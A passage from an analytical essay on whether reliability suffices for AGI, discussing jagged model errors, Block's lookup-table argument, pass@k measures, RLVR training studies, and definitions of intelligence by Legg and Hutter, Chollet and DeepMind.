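Critics who accept that the error rate is falling may still object to the kind of errors that remain. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, discusses these errors in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). "Jagged intelligence" is the common name for abilities so uneven that a model excels at some problems and fails at others very like them. Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI systems.

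She gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to primary-school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count, but someone who subtracts the five gets 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Those models are older than Astra, so the result may not apply to it. Still, Princeton's reliability tests, which include models from 2026, found that many agents did worse when given the same instructions in different words.

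The answer 185 suggests a procedure that uses every number in the problem, rather than a random slip. That procedure works on most textbook exercises because they seldom contain irrelevant numbers. Marcus's 2020 paper gives a simpler case, in which a small neural network is trained to repeat binary numbers that all end in 0. The network then repeats new numbers correctly as long as they also end in 0, but given 1111, it returns 1110. Its error rate is zero on a test of even numbers and 100 per cent on a test of odd numbers, so the rate depends entirely on which numbers the test contains. The pattern of errors shows that the network never learned to repeat numbers in general.

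Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that such errors, at one or a few tasks, don't disprove general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove general intelligence. A system built very differently from a brain should have different blind spots, and some of its failures will therefore look bizarre to us. People, too, fall for optical illusions that would look ridiculous to a creature immune to them. Marcus once cited image classifiers' failures on subtly altered pictures as evidence that the classifiers are superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply by citing research by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such classifiers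 respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see.

They are right about isolated blind spots. But failing the kiwi problems is worse than being fooled by an illusion, because the same failure can occur wherever a problem contains an irrelevant detail, as everyday problems often do. A model that fails this way can solve a narrower range of arithmetic problems than its benchmark score suggested, and calling the fault unreliability hides this.

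People can also work around their illusions. Someone may still see one of two equal lines as longer after measuring them, but she can trust the measurement. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* argues similarly that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers are likely to be weak, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. The Princeton results partly support him. The most accurate agent could hardly tell its successes from its failures, though the most reliable one did so fairly well. Another commenter compares the models to people with neurological disorders who have vague memories or can't see their own deficits, but who he thinks still have general intelligence.

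Mitchell's claim that one skill doesn't predict another needs a qualification. Ren, Basart and colleagues found that models that did well on one test of ability usually did well on others. Across whole subjects, one skill does predict another in models, as it does in people, at least when small models are compared with large ones. Performance is uneven at a finer scale, where a model can solve one version of a problem and fail another.

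The harm that errors do also depends on how easily users catch them. Obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out, while convincing ones get past users, who may stop checking once a model is right often enough. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong and its user catches 90 of them, so 10 get through. A later model gives only 20 wrong answers in 1,000, but they are more plausible and the user checks less carefully, so he catches four and 16 get through. The user is worse off with the second model even though it is more reliable. This is a reason to use the models cautiously, but it doesn't show that the second is less intelligent.

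### Three hard cases

Srinivasa Ramanujan, one of the most original mathematicians of the twentieth century, made serious errors. G. H. Hardy, who brought him to Cambridge, later judged that Ramanujan's early work on prime numbers was wrong. Nobody takes this as evidence against his general intelligence, and neither definition requires reliability. He made these errors on problems that most people couldn't begin, so he was still far more reliable on them than most people would be.

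A mathematician who was just as erratic about everything would be a harder case. Suppose she proves a theorem on Monday, can't add up a bill on Tuesday, and gets about three in five ordinary tasks right, with no pattern that anyone can find. Marcus's definition excludes her because most adults do much better, but that seems too strict. Most people would still say that she had general intelligence, because luck can't explain her successes across so many kinds of task. She would need someone to look after her, but living on her own takes more reliability than being intelligent does. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, so her unreliability would count against her under that definition.

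Tiredness makes people less reliable without making them less intelligent in any lasting sense. In 1998 Nicholas Taffinder and colleagues reported that surgeons who had been awake all night made about 20 per cent more errors on a simulator of keyhole surgery than surgeons who had slept. In Chomsky's terms, tiredness reduces a surgeon's performance but not her competence. A definition of general intelligence that includes reliability therefore has to specify the conditions, and it is reasonable to judge a surgeon when she is rested.

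Bad conditions excuse a failure only when somebody can improve them without using the ability in question. A hospital can send a tired surgeon home without knowing anything about the operation. But to give a language model good conditions for the kiwi problem, someone has to delete the remark about small kiwis. To do that, they have to know that the kiwis' size doesn't matter, which is the part of the problem the model couldn't work out.

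The third case is a model that wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad and then fails a simple puzzle. Chen and colleagues would say that it has general intelligence and made an error, as people do. Marcus would say that it lacks the reliability that general intelligence requires. One failure isn't enough to decide between them. An examiner could write a hundred new versions of the puzzle, changing the names, numbers and irrelevant details. If the model solves 98 of them, the first failure was a lapse, and a critic who denied it general intelligence for that would have to deny it to many people too. If it solves 30, it can't do puzzles of that kind, despite its gold medal. Either result would cover only one kind of puzzle, so the examiner would have to repeat the test with many other ordinary tasks to learn much about general intelligence.

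General intelligence requires some reliability, then, because a system that succeeds only by luck can't do the task. It doesn't seem to require as much as Marcus asks for, let alone the near-perfection a business may want. This is a difficulty for the view that models lack only truthfulness, persistence and reliability. If the required amount is modest, the best models have probably reached it on many kinds of task, and further gains in reliability on those tasks will make them more useful without bringing them closer to general intelligence.

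## Whether perfect reliability would be enough

Suppose a developer fixed every fault that users complain about, and the model never failed at any of its tasks. Whether it had general intelligence would depend on what those tasks were, because reliability is always measured on a specified set of tasks.

### A fixed list, or everything a person could do

Perfect reliability is too easy to achieve on a fixed list of tasks. A pocket calculator gets every sum on its list right, and the question database with a calculator attached correctly answers every question it attempts, but nobody would call either generally intelligent.

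Suppose the set contains everything a person could do, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. A model that never failed at any of these would have general intelligence by definition, but only because of how the tasks were chosen. A man who speaks only French needs only fluency in nine other languages to be a polyglot, but that still means learning nine languages. Similarly, a model that lacks only reliability across this set may lack almost any ability.

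Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, finds nearly the same dilemma in the popular definition of AGI as a system that can solve any problem. If "any problem" has no limits, no program can meet the definition, because some problems have been proven unsolvable by any program. One is the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop. If the problems are restricted until success is possible, the meaning of the definition depends entirely on which problems remain. Limiting them to problems people can solve probably avoids the impossibility, since nobody has a general method for the halting problem either, but the definition would still depend on which problems those are.

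People who think that models lack only reliability usually have in mind a set of tasks between these two. They believe that models already have the breadth, so the natural set is a model's present range, meaning the tasks at which it sometimes succeeds. Whether a model that never failed within that range had general intelligence would depend on how much the range covered.

In another middle case, examiners draw a hidden sample from a large population of tasks, as ARC Prize does with its private puzzle games. The developer can't prepare for each item, so reliability on the sample is evidence of generality, but only within that population, since a model that never fails at puzzles on a coloured grid may be unable to draft a lease.

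### Block's table of conversations

The calculator could be called a poor example because its list is so narrow. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose list leaves out almost nothing. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies. That idea underlies the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

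Block imagined a team of programmers who write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party says only sensible things, and a machine that stores them all. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth. The machine always replies sensibly, but it only looks up strings of letters. Block concluded that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

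The machine can even do things that seem to require learning. Each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so the judge could invent a card game and explain the rules, and the machine would play it well. But the programmers would already have written out that conversation and all its continuations. The machine never faces an unfamiliar task, so its perfect record isn't evidence that it could handle one.

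Nobody could build this machine, though. Suppose the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, which is far too few. After 30 turns there would be 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible histories, and the table would need a reply to each. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, and replied that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

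The reply is fair, but anyone judging a real system also needs to know what its success is evidence of. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can store only a tiny fraction of those 10⁹⁰ replies. If it still talks sensibly for an hour with anyone who tries it, it must work out most of its replies from something much smaller than a list. Perfect reliability over a set far too large to store is therefore strong evidence of generality, even though Block showed that it isn't proof.

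Perfect reliability is much weaker evidence of general intelligence when the set of tasks is small enough for a model to store the answers. The solutions to 135 puzzle games would fit easily into a model's parameters, which is a good reason to keep most of the games private. A large set has the same problem if thousands of judges all ask for the same few hundred things, because they test the model only on those.

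### Range and rate

Two measures of repeated attempts separate the range of tasks a model can do from the rate at which it succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With ten attempts, they give very different pictures of the same model:

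| Success on one try | At least one success in ten (pass@10) | Ten successes in ten (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 35% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 90% |

A task that the model solves 30 per cent of the time is almost certainly within its range, but nobody could rely on the model to do it. More attempts don't help with a task that it never solves.

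Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a model solves 60 of them 30 per cent of the time each and never solves the other 40. Its average score on a single try is 18 per cent. A developer then trains it until it solves each of the first 60 tasks 99 per cent of the time. The single-try score more than triples, to 59 per cent, and the average pass^10 rises from almost zero to 54 per cent. Pass@10 rises only from 58 to 60 per cent, because the model still can't do the other 40 tasks. Someone who saw only the single-try score might think the model had learned to do many new tasks.

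Repeated failure can't show that a model's success rate is exactly zero. A model that fails 256 times in a row probably has a success rate below about 1.2 per cent, but the rate could still be one in a thousand. Researchers who call a problem unsolvable for a model therefore mean that the model didn't solve it in some stated number of tries. That number has to be realistic, since a program that typed at random would eventually solve any problem.

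Researchers also don't know *p*, so they estimate pass@k with a formula from OpenAI's Codex paper. They draw *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and work out how likely a random choice of *k* attempts is to include a success:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53 per cent.

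### Training that raises the rate

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to find out what a common kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), changes. In RLVR, a program scores each of the model's attempts, for example by comparing the final answer with the right one or by running the model's code on tests. Many people had assumed that models discover new ways of reasoning through this training, as game-playing programs have discovered new strategies.

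For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, before and after the training. They used six benchmarks, ranging from primary-school word problems to AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. They drew up to 1,024 answers to each problem, depending on the benchmark.

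The trained models were better on a single try, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. The pattern was similar for programming and for problems with pictures.

They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a longer course of training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, holding back 821 others as a test:

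| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's single-try success rate on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share it could solve within 256 tries fell slightly. On new problems, most of the benefit came in the first 150 training steps. The next 300 steps raised single-try success by 3 points but lowered the share solvable within 256 tries by more than 4 points.

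The evidence that the range didn't widen is stronger than the evidence that it shrank. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three left pass@256 on the new problems unchanged or slightly higher, and three lowered it by up to 2 points. All six more than doubled single-try success, but the trained models' single-try scores were still more than 40 points below the untrained model's pass@256. The training therefore left them far from reliable on the problems the untrained model could sometimes solve.

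Results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained one solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model hadn't, and failed at four that its starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues also checked how probable the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems were under the untrained model. The untrained model assigned them high probabilities, similar to those of its own more typical answers, but two problems are a very small sample.

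In distillation, unlike this training, a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting model no matter how many tries each was given, so small models can come to solve a wider range of problems when they learn from an outside source.

### Why failed problems teach so little

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the usual form of RLVR has trouble widening a model's range. A common algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

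advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that one of eight attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the successful attempt more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. All eight attempts fail only 6 per cent of the time on a problem that the model solves 30 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent of the time on one that it solves once in a thousand tries. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model can already solve in a few attempts.

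To get around this, Cai and colleagues find problems that a model solves only after many tries or fails to solve in 256. They train the model briefly on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then return to reinforcement learning, and repeat the cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point.

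The teacher's roughly sixty worked solutions can't contain the methods for every problem in the tests, so distillation can't fully explain the models' new range. The models probably had much of the necessary knowledge already and needed help to use it, like a model that learns to answer questions on customs duties from a few examples about income tax. If so, judging a model by 256 failures in a row can also underestimate what it is close to being able to do.

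### Disputes over the finding

Researchers have disagreed about Yue and colleagues' conclusion since it appeared. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right about different stages of training. At first, training reinforces what the model already tends to write, which can narrow its range. If training continues long enough, it may start to strengthen promising tokens that were initially improbable, which can widen that range. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result.

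Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@k itself because it counts right answers reached by bad reasoning, and with hundreds of tries an untrained model will reach some answers that way. They counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version at every number of tries up to 1,024.

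Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read solutions to the hardest problems themselves. Of 25 primary-school problems that the untrained model rarely solved, it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24. But they had only a handful of AIME problems to check, and one of the solutions they print as correct reasoning contains two errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items it lists. The untrained model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it gets the right answer, 73.

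The objection has limits too. Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read, so they had a model with 8 billion parameters judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Luck also matters less in programming, where code has to pass a whole set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there. The evidence from programming is mixed, though, because Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model stayed ahead on a newer set of programming problems.

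Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why training on final answers alone can improve the reasoning behind them. If correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to lead to a right answer, attempts with correct reasoning earn more reward on average, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But the theorem concerns how often a model reasons correctly. If the model never does so on a problem, training has no correct reasoning to reinforce.

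Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in the total can hide real gains. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on that problem can't meaningfully raise the figure, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. They found that early in ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 tries, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

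They then trained the model only on problems at which all eight of its attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the starting level on harder benchmarks. GRPO's formula would give such problems no weight, but their version made each failed attempt less likely, which leaves more probability for attempts the model hadn't made, including correct ones. A refined version raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was less than half a point or nothing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also used models of only one size and a single set of training problems.

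The model may always have had a small chance of solving some of the problems it became able to solve. A model with a one-in-500 chance on a problem fails all 256 tries about 60 per cent of the time. If training raises that chance to one in 20, the model will appear to have gained a new ability, though only its success rate has changed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and the other works that define ability allow the change to be described either way, because they don't specify how rare a success can be before it stops counting.

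*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) offers a cleaner case, in which a model that reads images had to find its way through mazes. Before training, the model never solved a maze with at least five steps or at least two turns, even in 512 tries. After training, it solved about 10 per cent of those with two turns. Mazes are a narrow field, but the improvement is hard to explain as better use of solutions the model already produced occasionally.

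*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is closer to the view of Yue and colleagues. It argues that, without outside exploration, ordinary RLVR mostly redistributes probability among the kinds of solution the model already samples. On balance, the evidence supports a weaker version of their conclusion. The usual training mainly makes models more likely to solve problems already within their reach. It only slightly widens the range of problems they can solve, unless developers target the model's failures or add outside help. The language models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters and received far less training than the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of this applies to GPT-6 Astra.

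Someone who says that models lack only reliability therefore can't count on reliability training to make them broader. That training would be enough for general intelligence only if the models already had the necessary breadth.

### Long chains of reliable steps

The best reply is that rate and range are less separate than the formulas suggest, because a large task consists of small ones. A long proof can establish something nobody knew even though a good student could check every step. If a task takes 1,000 steps and one error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only about a 1 per cent chance of finishing even once in 256 tries, so the task would fall outside its range on any practical test. At 99.99 per cent per step, the model would usually finish, so greater reliability at steps it already knew would have widened the range of tasks it could do.

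The maze result may be partly an example of this, since a five-step maze calls for the same kinds of move as a two-step one. The growth in METR's time horizons may be another. Combining small steps is the strongest case for thinking that reliability could produce general intelligence, because it doesn't assume a general set of tasks from the start. The model becomes reliable at a fixed list of small steps and gains breadth by combining them.

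But the list has to contain the right steps. A program that can only add and multiply whole numbers will never produce one half, however long and reliably it runs, because the results are always whole numbers. The defender can answer that language models know an enormous variety of steps. That may be true, but it is a claim about their breadth, which reliability doesn't establish.

A harder problem is choosing which step to take. Suppose that each point in a 50-step proof allows ten valid steps, only one of which leads to the theorem. A model that carries out every step perfectly but chooses at random has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of proving the theorem. A computer program can go through every possible string of symbols in order of length and check whether each is a valid proof. It never makes an error, and given enough time it will prove every theorem that follows from its axioms. But with 50 symbols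 there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, so the program would need an impossible amount of time, just as Block's machine would need an impossible amount of space.

The defender could count choosing the next step as a step itself and require the model to do it reliably. That would be enough for proofs. But reliably choosing a good next step in any problem, including an unfamiliar one, is most of what people mean by general intelligence, so this requirement adds generality to truthfulness, persistence and reliability. The argument from long chains works best where choosing is easy, such as when a program can check after each step whether the model is getting closer.

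### Generality in place of intelligence

Another defence holds that once a system performs broadly and reliably, there is nothing further for the word "intelligence" to describe. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) come close to this view in *On the Measure of a Model*. They propose that researchers stop asking whether a model is intelligent and instead ask "how generally and reliably it performs". They point out that models' results on ARC Prize's earlier puzzles don't match their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Their proposal is about how to evaluate models, and they don't claim that reliability is sufficient for intelligence. But if they are right, someone who shows that a model performs broadly and reliably doesn't also need to show that it is intelligent.

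They define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from an environment *Q*, which gives the probability of each task. They reject two other assumptions: that some fixed set of tasks captures what matters, and that a hidden quality called intelligence explains success. In their example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains her robot on all three games, and it does well. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and his robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quantity works for three such different games.

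The first robot does well at polo because polo was in its environment from the start. The example doesn't show how it would do at tennis. Widening the environment is good advice for engineers, but it only lengthens the list, and the same dilemma arises over what *Q* contains.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average isn't enough, because two models can have the same average when one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other also fails at trivial ones. They plot success against difficulty, measure how widely the successes spread over the scale, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. A model scores high if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it, and low if it has the jagged abilities that Mitchell describes.

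On its own, however, the formula can give a weaker model a higher score. For a model that succeeds at everything up to difficulty *H* and at nothing beyond, the formula as printed gives a generality of √(12/*H*³), which is about 3.5 when *H* is 1 and about 0.4 when *H* is 4. A model that masters tasks four times as hard therefore appears only an eighth as general. The measure makes sense for comparing models of similar ability, and an examiner who uses it also has to report the level of difficulty each model reaches.

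Dhar and colleagues also distinguish two parts of the error in testing a model *m* times on each of *n* tasks. One part shrinks as *m* grows, and the other shrinks as *n* grows. They then combine these into a single term that shrinks as *n* times *m* grows, but that doesn't follow. A million attempts at one task would measure the success rate on that task almost perfectly but provide very little information about any other, so examiners need more tasks to learn about a model's breadth.

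### Success relative to a distribution

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same dependence on a set of tasks. It defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a performance measure and a resource budget. Majumdar argues that without these, the statement that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false. The definition has nine requirements, including breadth, adaptation, transfer from earlier tasks, robustness, calibration and tool use. Breadth requires an agent to reach a set level of performance with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn from the distribution, where δ is the failure rate the examiner tolerates.

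Majumdar's definition of AGI requires, among other things, that access to tools raise an agent's average performance by some minimum amount. An agent that was perfectly reliable even without tools couldn't improve, so it wouldn't count as AGI under the definition as written. Majumdar could easily fix this by exempting agents that have no room to improve.

Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses two distributions with a single task each, one that the agent does well and one that it does badly. This shows that the distribution matters in principle, but not that a system would count as AGI under one reasonable description of what people do all day and fail to under another.

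In the next theorem, on fragility, Majumdar states that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop an agent from qualifying as AGI if there is at least one task it fails. The proof moves some of the probability onto such a task, but it has to move more than δ. Suppose δ is 5 per cent, so the examiner tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks, and an agent succeeds at everything in the original distribution. Moving 6 per cent of the probability onto a task it can't do disqualifies it. Moving 1 per cent leaves it succeeding 99 per cent of the time, well within the tolerance. Small changes therefore disqualify only an agent that is already near the limit. The proof of a similar theorem, about robustness, works only when the examiner tolerates no failures.

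Majumdar also argues that no finite test can settle the matter for every possible distribution. A test can miss a task that is very rare in the distribution. But if the agent fails at a task that makes up 6 per cent of the distribution, a random test of 100 tasks will include it 99.8 per cent of the time. By a further theorem, no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. Someone could still test a particular agent on a sample of tasks and state how confident they were in the result.

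The theorem most directly relevant to perfect reliability is that an agent's average score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst single task. An agent that fails at even one task can therefore score badly under a distribution made up mostly of that task. But an agent that succeeds at every task in the family scores perfectly under every distribution.

Even a perfect reliability score covers only the family of tasks that was tested. If the family contains only text tasks that take up to an hour, a perfect score doesn't show whether the agent could run a shop for a year. If it contains every task that people do today, it's still unclear how the agent would handle a job that doesn't exist yet.

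## Breadth, novelty and learning

Nobody can test an agent on a job that doesn't exist yet, so a definition of general intelligence has to cover unfamiliar tasks indirectly. One approach is to average an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate. Another is to measure how efficiently the agent learns new skills, and a third is to list the mental abilities that people use and test the agent on each one. All three measure abilities that truthfulness, persistence and reliability don't guarantee.

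### Legg and Hutter's formula

After comparing many psychologists' definitions of intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter concluded in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula, which the critics of Chen and colleagues cited, makes this exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

An agent π is any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far, and an environment μ returns an observation and a reward after each action. As before, *V* is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, which is at most 1, *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and Σ sums the results over every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment's weight halves with every extra bit of *K*.

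Nobody tells the agent an environment's rules, so it has to work out from the rewards what counts as doing well. The formula therefore includes learning, although it has no explicit term for it.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter therefore give simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

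Two of Legg and Hutter's examples show how much breadth counts in Υ, their measure of intelligence. Deep Blue plays superb chess and nothing else. A much cruder agent keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, takes the action that looks best nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. The crude agent has the higher Υ because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, while Deep Blue gets almost no reward outside one complicated game.

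The formula also doesn't penalise inconsistency itself. Suppose one agent earns 0.6 on every attempt in every environment, while another earns 1 on six attempts out of ten and 0 on the other four. Both have an expected reward of 0.6, so they have the same Υ. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*. If an agent randomly picks one of several other agents at the start of each environment and imitates it throughout, its intelligence is the weighted average of theirs. An even mixture of an agent that scores 0.8 and one that scores 0.2 therefore scores 0.5, the same as a consistently mediocre agent.

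Greater reliability raises Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, whenever it raises the average reward, especially in environments that give a reward only after a long run of correct moves. Persistence can also help. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only its next reward will never choose to climb. Truthfulness raises Υ only in environments that reward it.

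Legg and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the computer used to measure program length. A more serious problem for judging language models is that people might not score very well. The human brain, they suggest, may be too specialised for input from the human senses to do much better than some learning algorithms across all environments. Nearly everything people do for a living would take a very long program to describe, so it would have almost no weight in Υ.

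### Chollet's account of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a stated range of tasks. He takes three things into account: the system's priors (what it knows before it starts), its experience (what it gets to practise on) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the final test differs from the practice). His full formula is elaborate, but in outline a system's score is the average over tasks of

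skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two people who have never played anything similar reach the same level at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. They now have equal skill, but the first learned about a thousand times as efficiently.

Chollet warns that unlimited priors or experience can produce a system with great skill at any number of tasks but hardly any ability to generalise. A model trained heavily on every task in its range could therefore be perfectly reliable at them all and still have little intelligence in his sense. LeCun's remark about teenagers who learn to drive in 20 hours and Bach's about systems that have to read the entire Internet make sense as objections under this definition.

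Legg and Hutter had already considered an older version of this idea, the psychologist H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". They ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but makes errors an adult would avoid, is as intelligent as the adult. Their answer depends on how much time the agent has. Solving a hard problem immediately mostly takes experience, while a system with unlimited time might solve it by trying everything. They conclude that intelligence is adapting as quickly as the problem allows, which is close to Chollet's view.

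*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea of intelligence reduces to it. This doubt seems justified, because a retired physicist who learns slowly can still solve problems that a quick twelve-year-old can't, and people would call that intelligence too.

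It is also hard to decide what counts as a language model's experience. Counting all of pre-training makes any model look far less efficient than a child, but excluding it leaves out the source of much of the model's skill. ARC-AGI-3 partly avoids this problem by using games unlike anything familiar and counting only the moves a player takes. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra took 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level, on average, than the people who solved the games. This is good evidence that Astra can learn quickly within one game, although it doesn't carry what it learned into the next.

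### DeepMind's levels and faculties

Other definitions use people as the standard. *Levels of AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2023) grades performance and generality separately. Performance runs from Level 0 (no AI) through Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent (at least matching the median skilled adult), Expert (90th percentile) and Virtuoso (99th percentile) to Level 5, Superhuman (better than everybody). According to the version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), Deep Blue is a Virtuoso narrow system, and nobody has yet built a Virtuoso AGI. Making Deep Blue more reliable might raise its performance level, but it would remain a narrow system.

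A more detailed framework from DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

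Examiners would give the same unpublished tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, under the same conditions and with the same tools. For each faculty, they would report the share of people the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do.

Metacognition covers part of truthfulness, since it includes recognising what one doesn't know. Memory, sustained attention and planning cover much of persistence. Burnell and colleagues also separate learning from memory. A model fails at learning if it recalls old facts but can't update them, and at memory if it takes in a new fact and later loses it. When a model is unreliable, they treat the variation between its attempts as a source of uncertainty in the scores rather than a failure of any one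 faculty. They leave a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, to separate tests. A model that was truthful, persistent and consistent could therefore still be worse than most people at perception, reasoning or understanding others.

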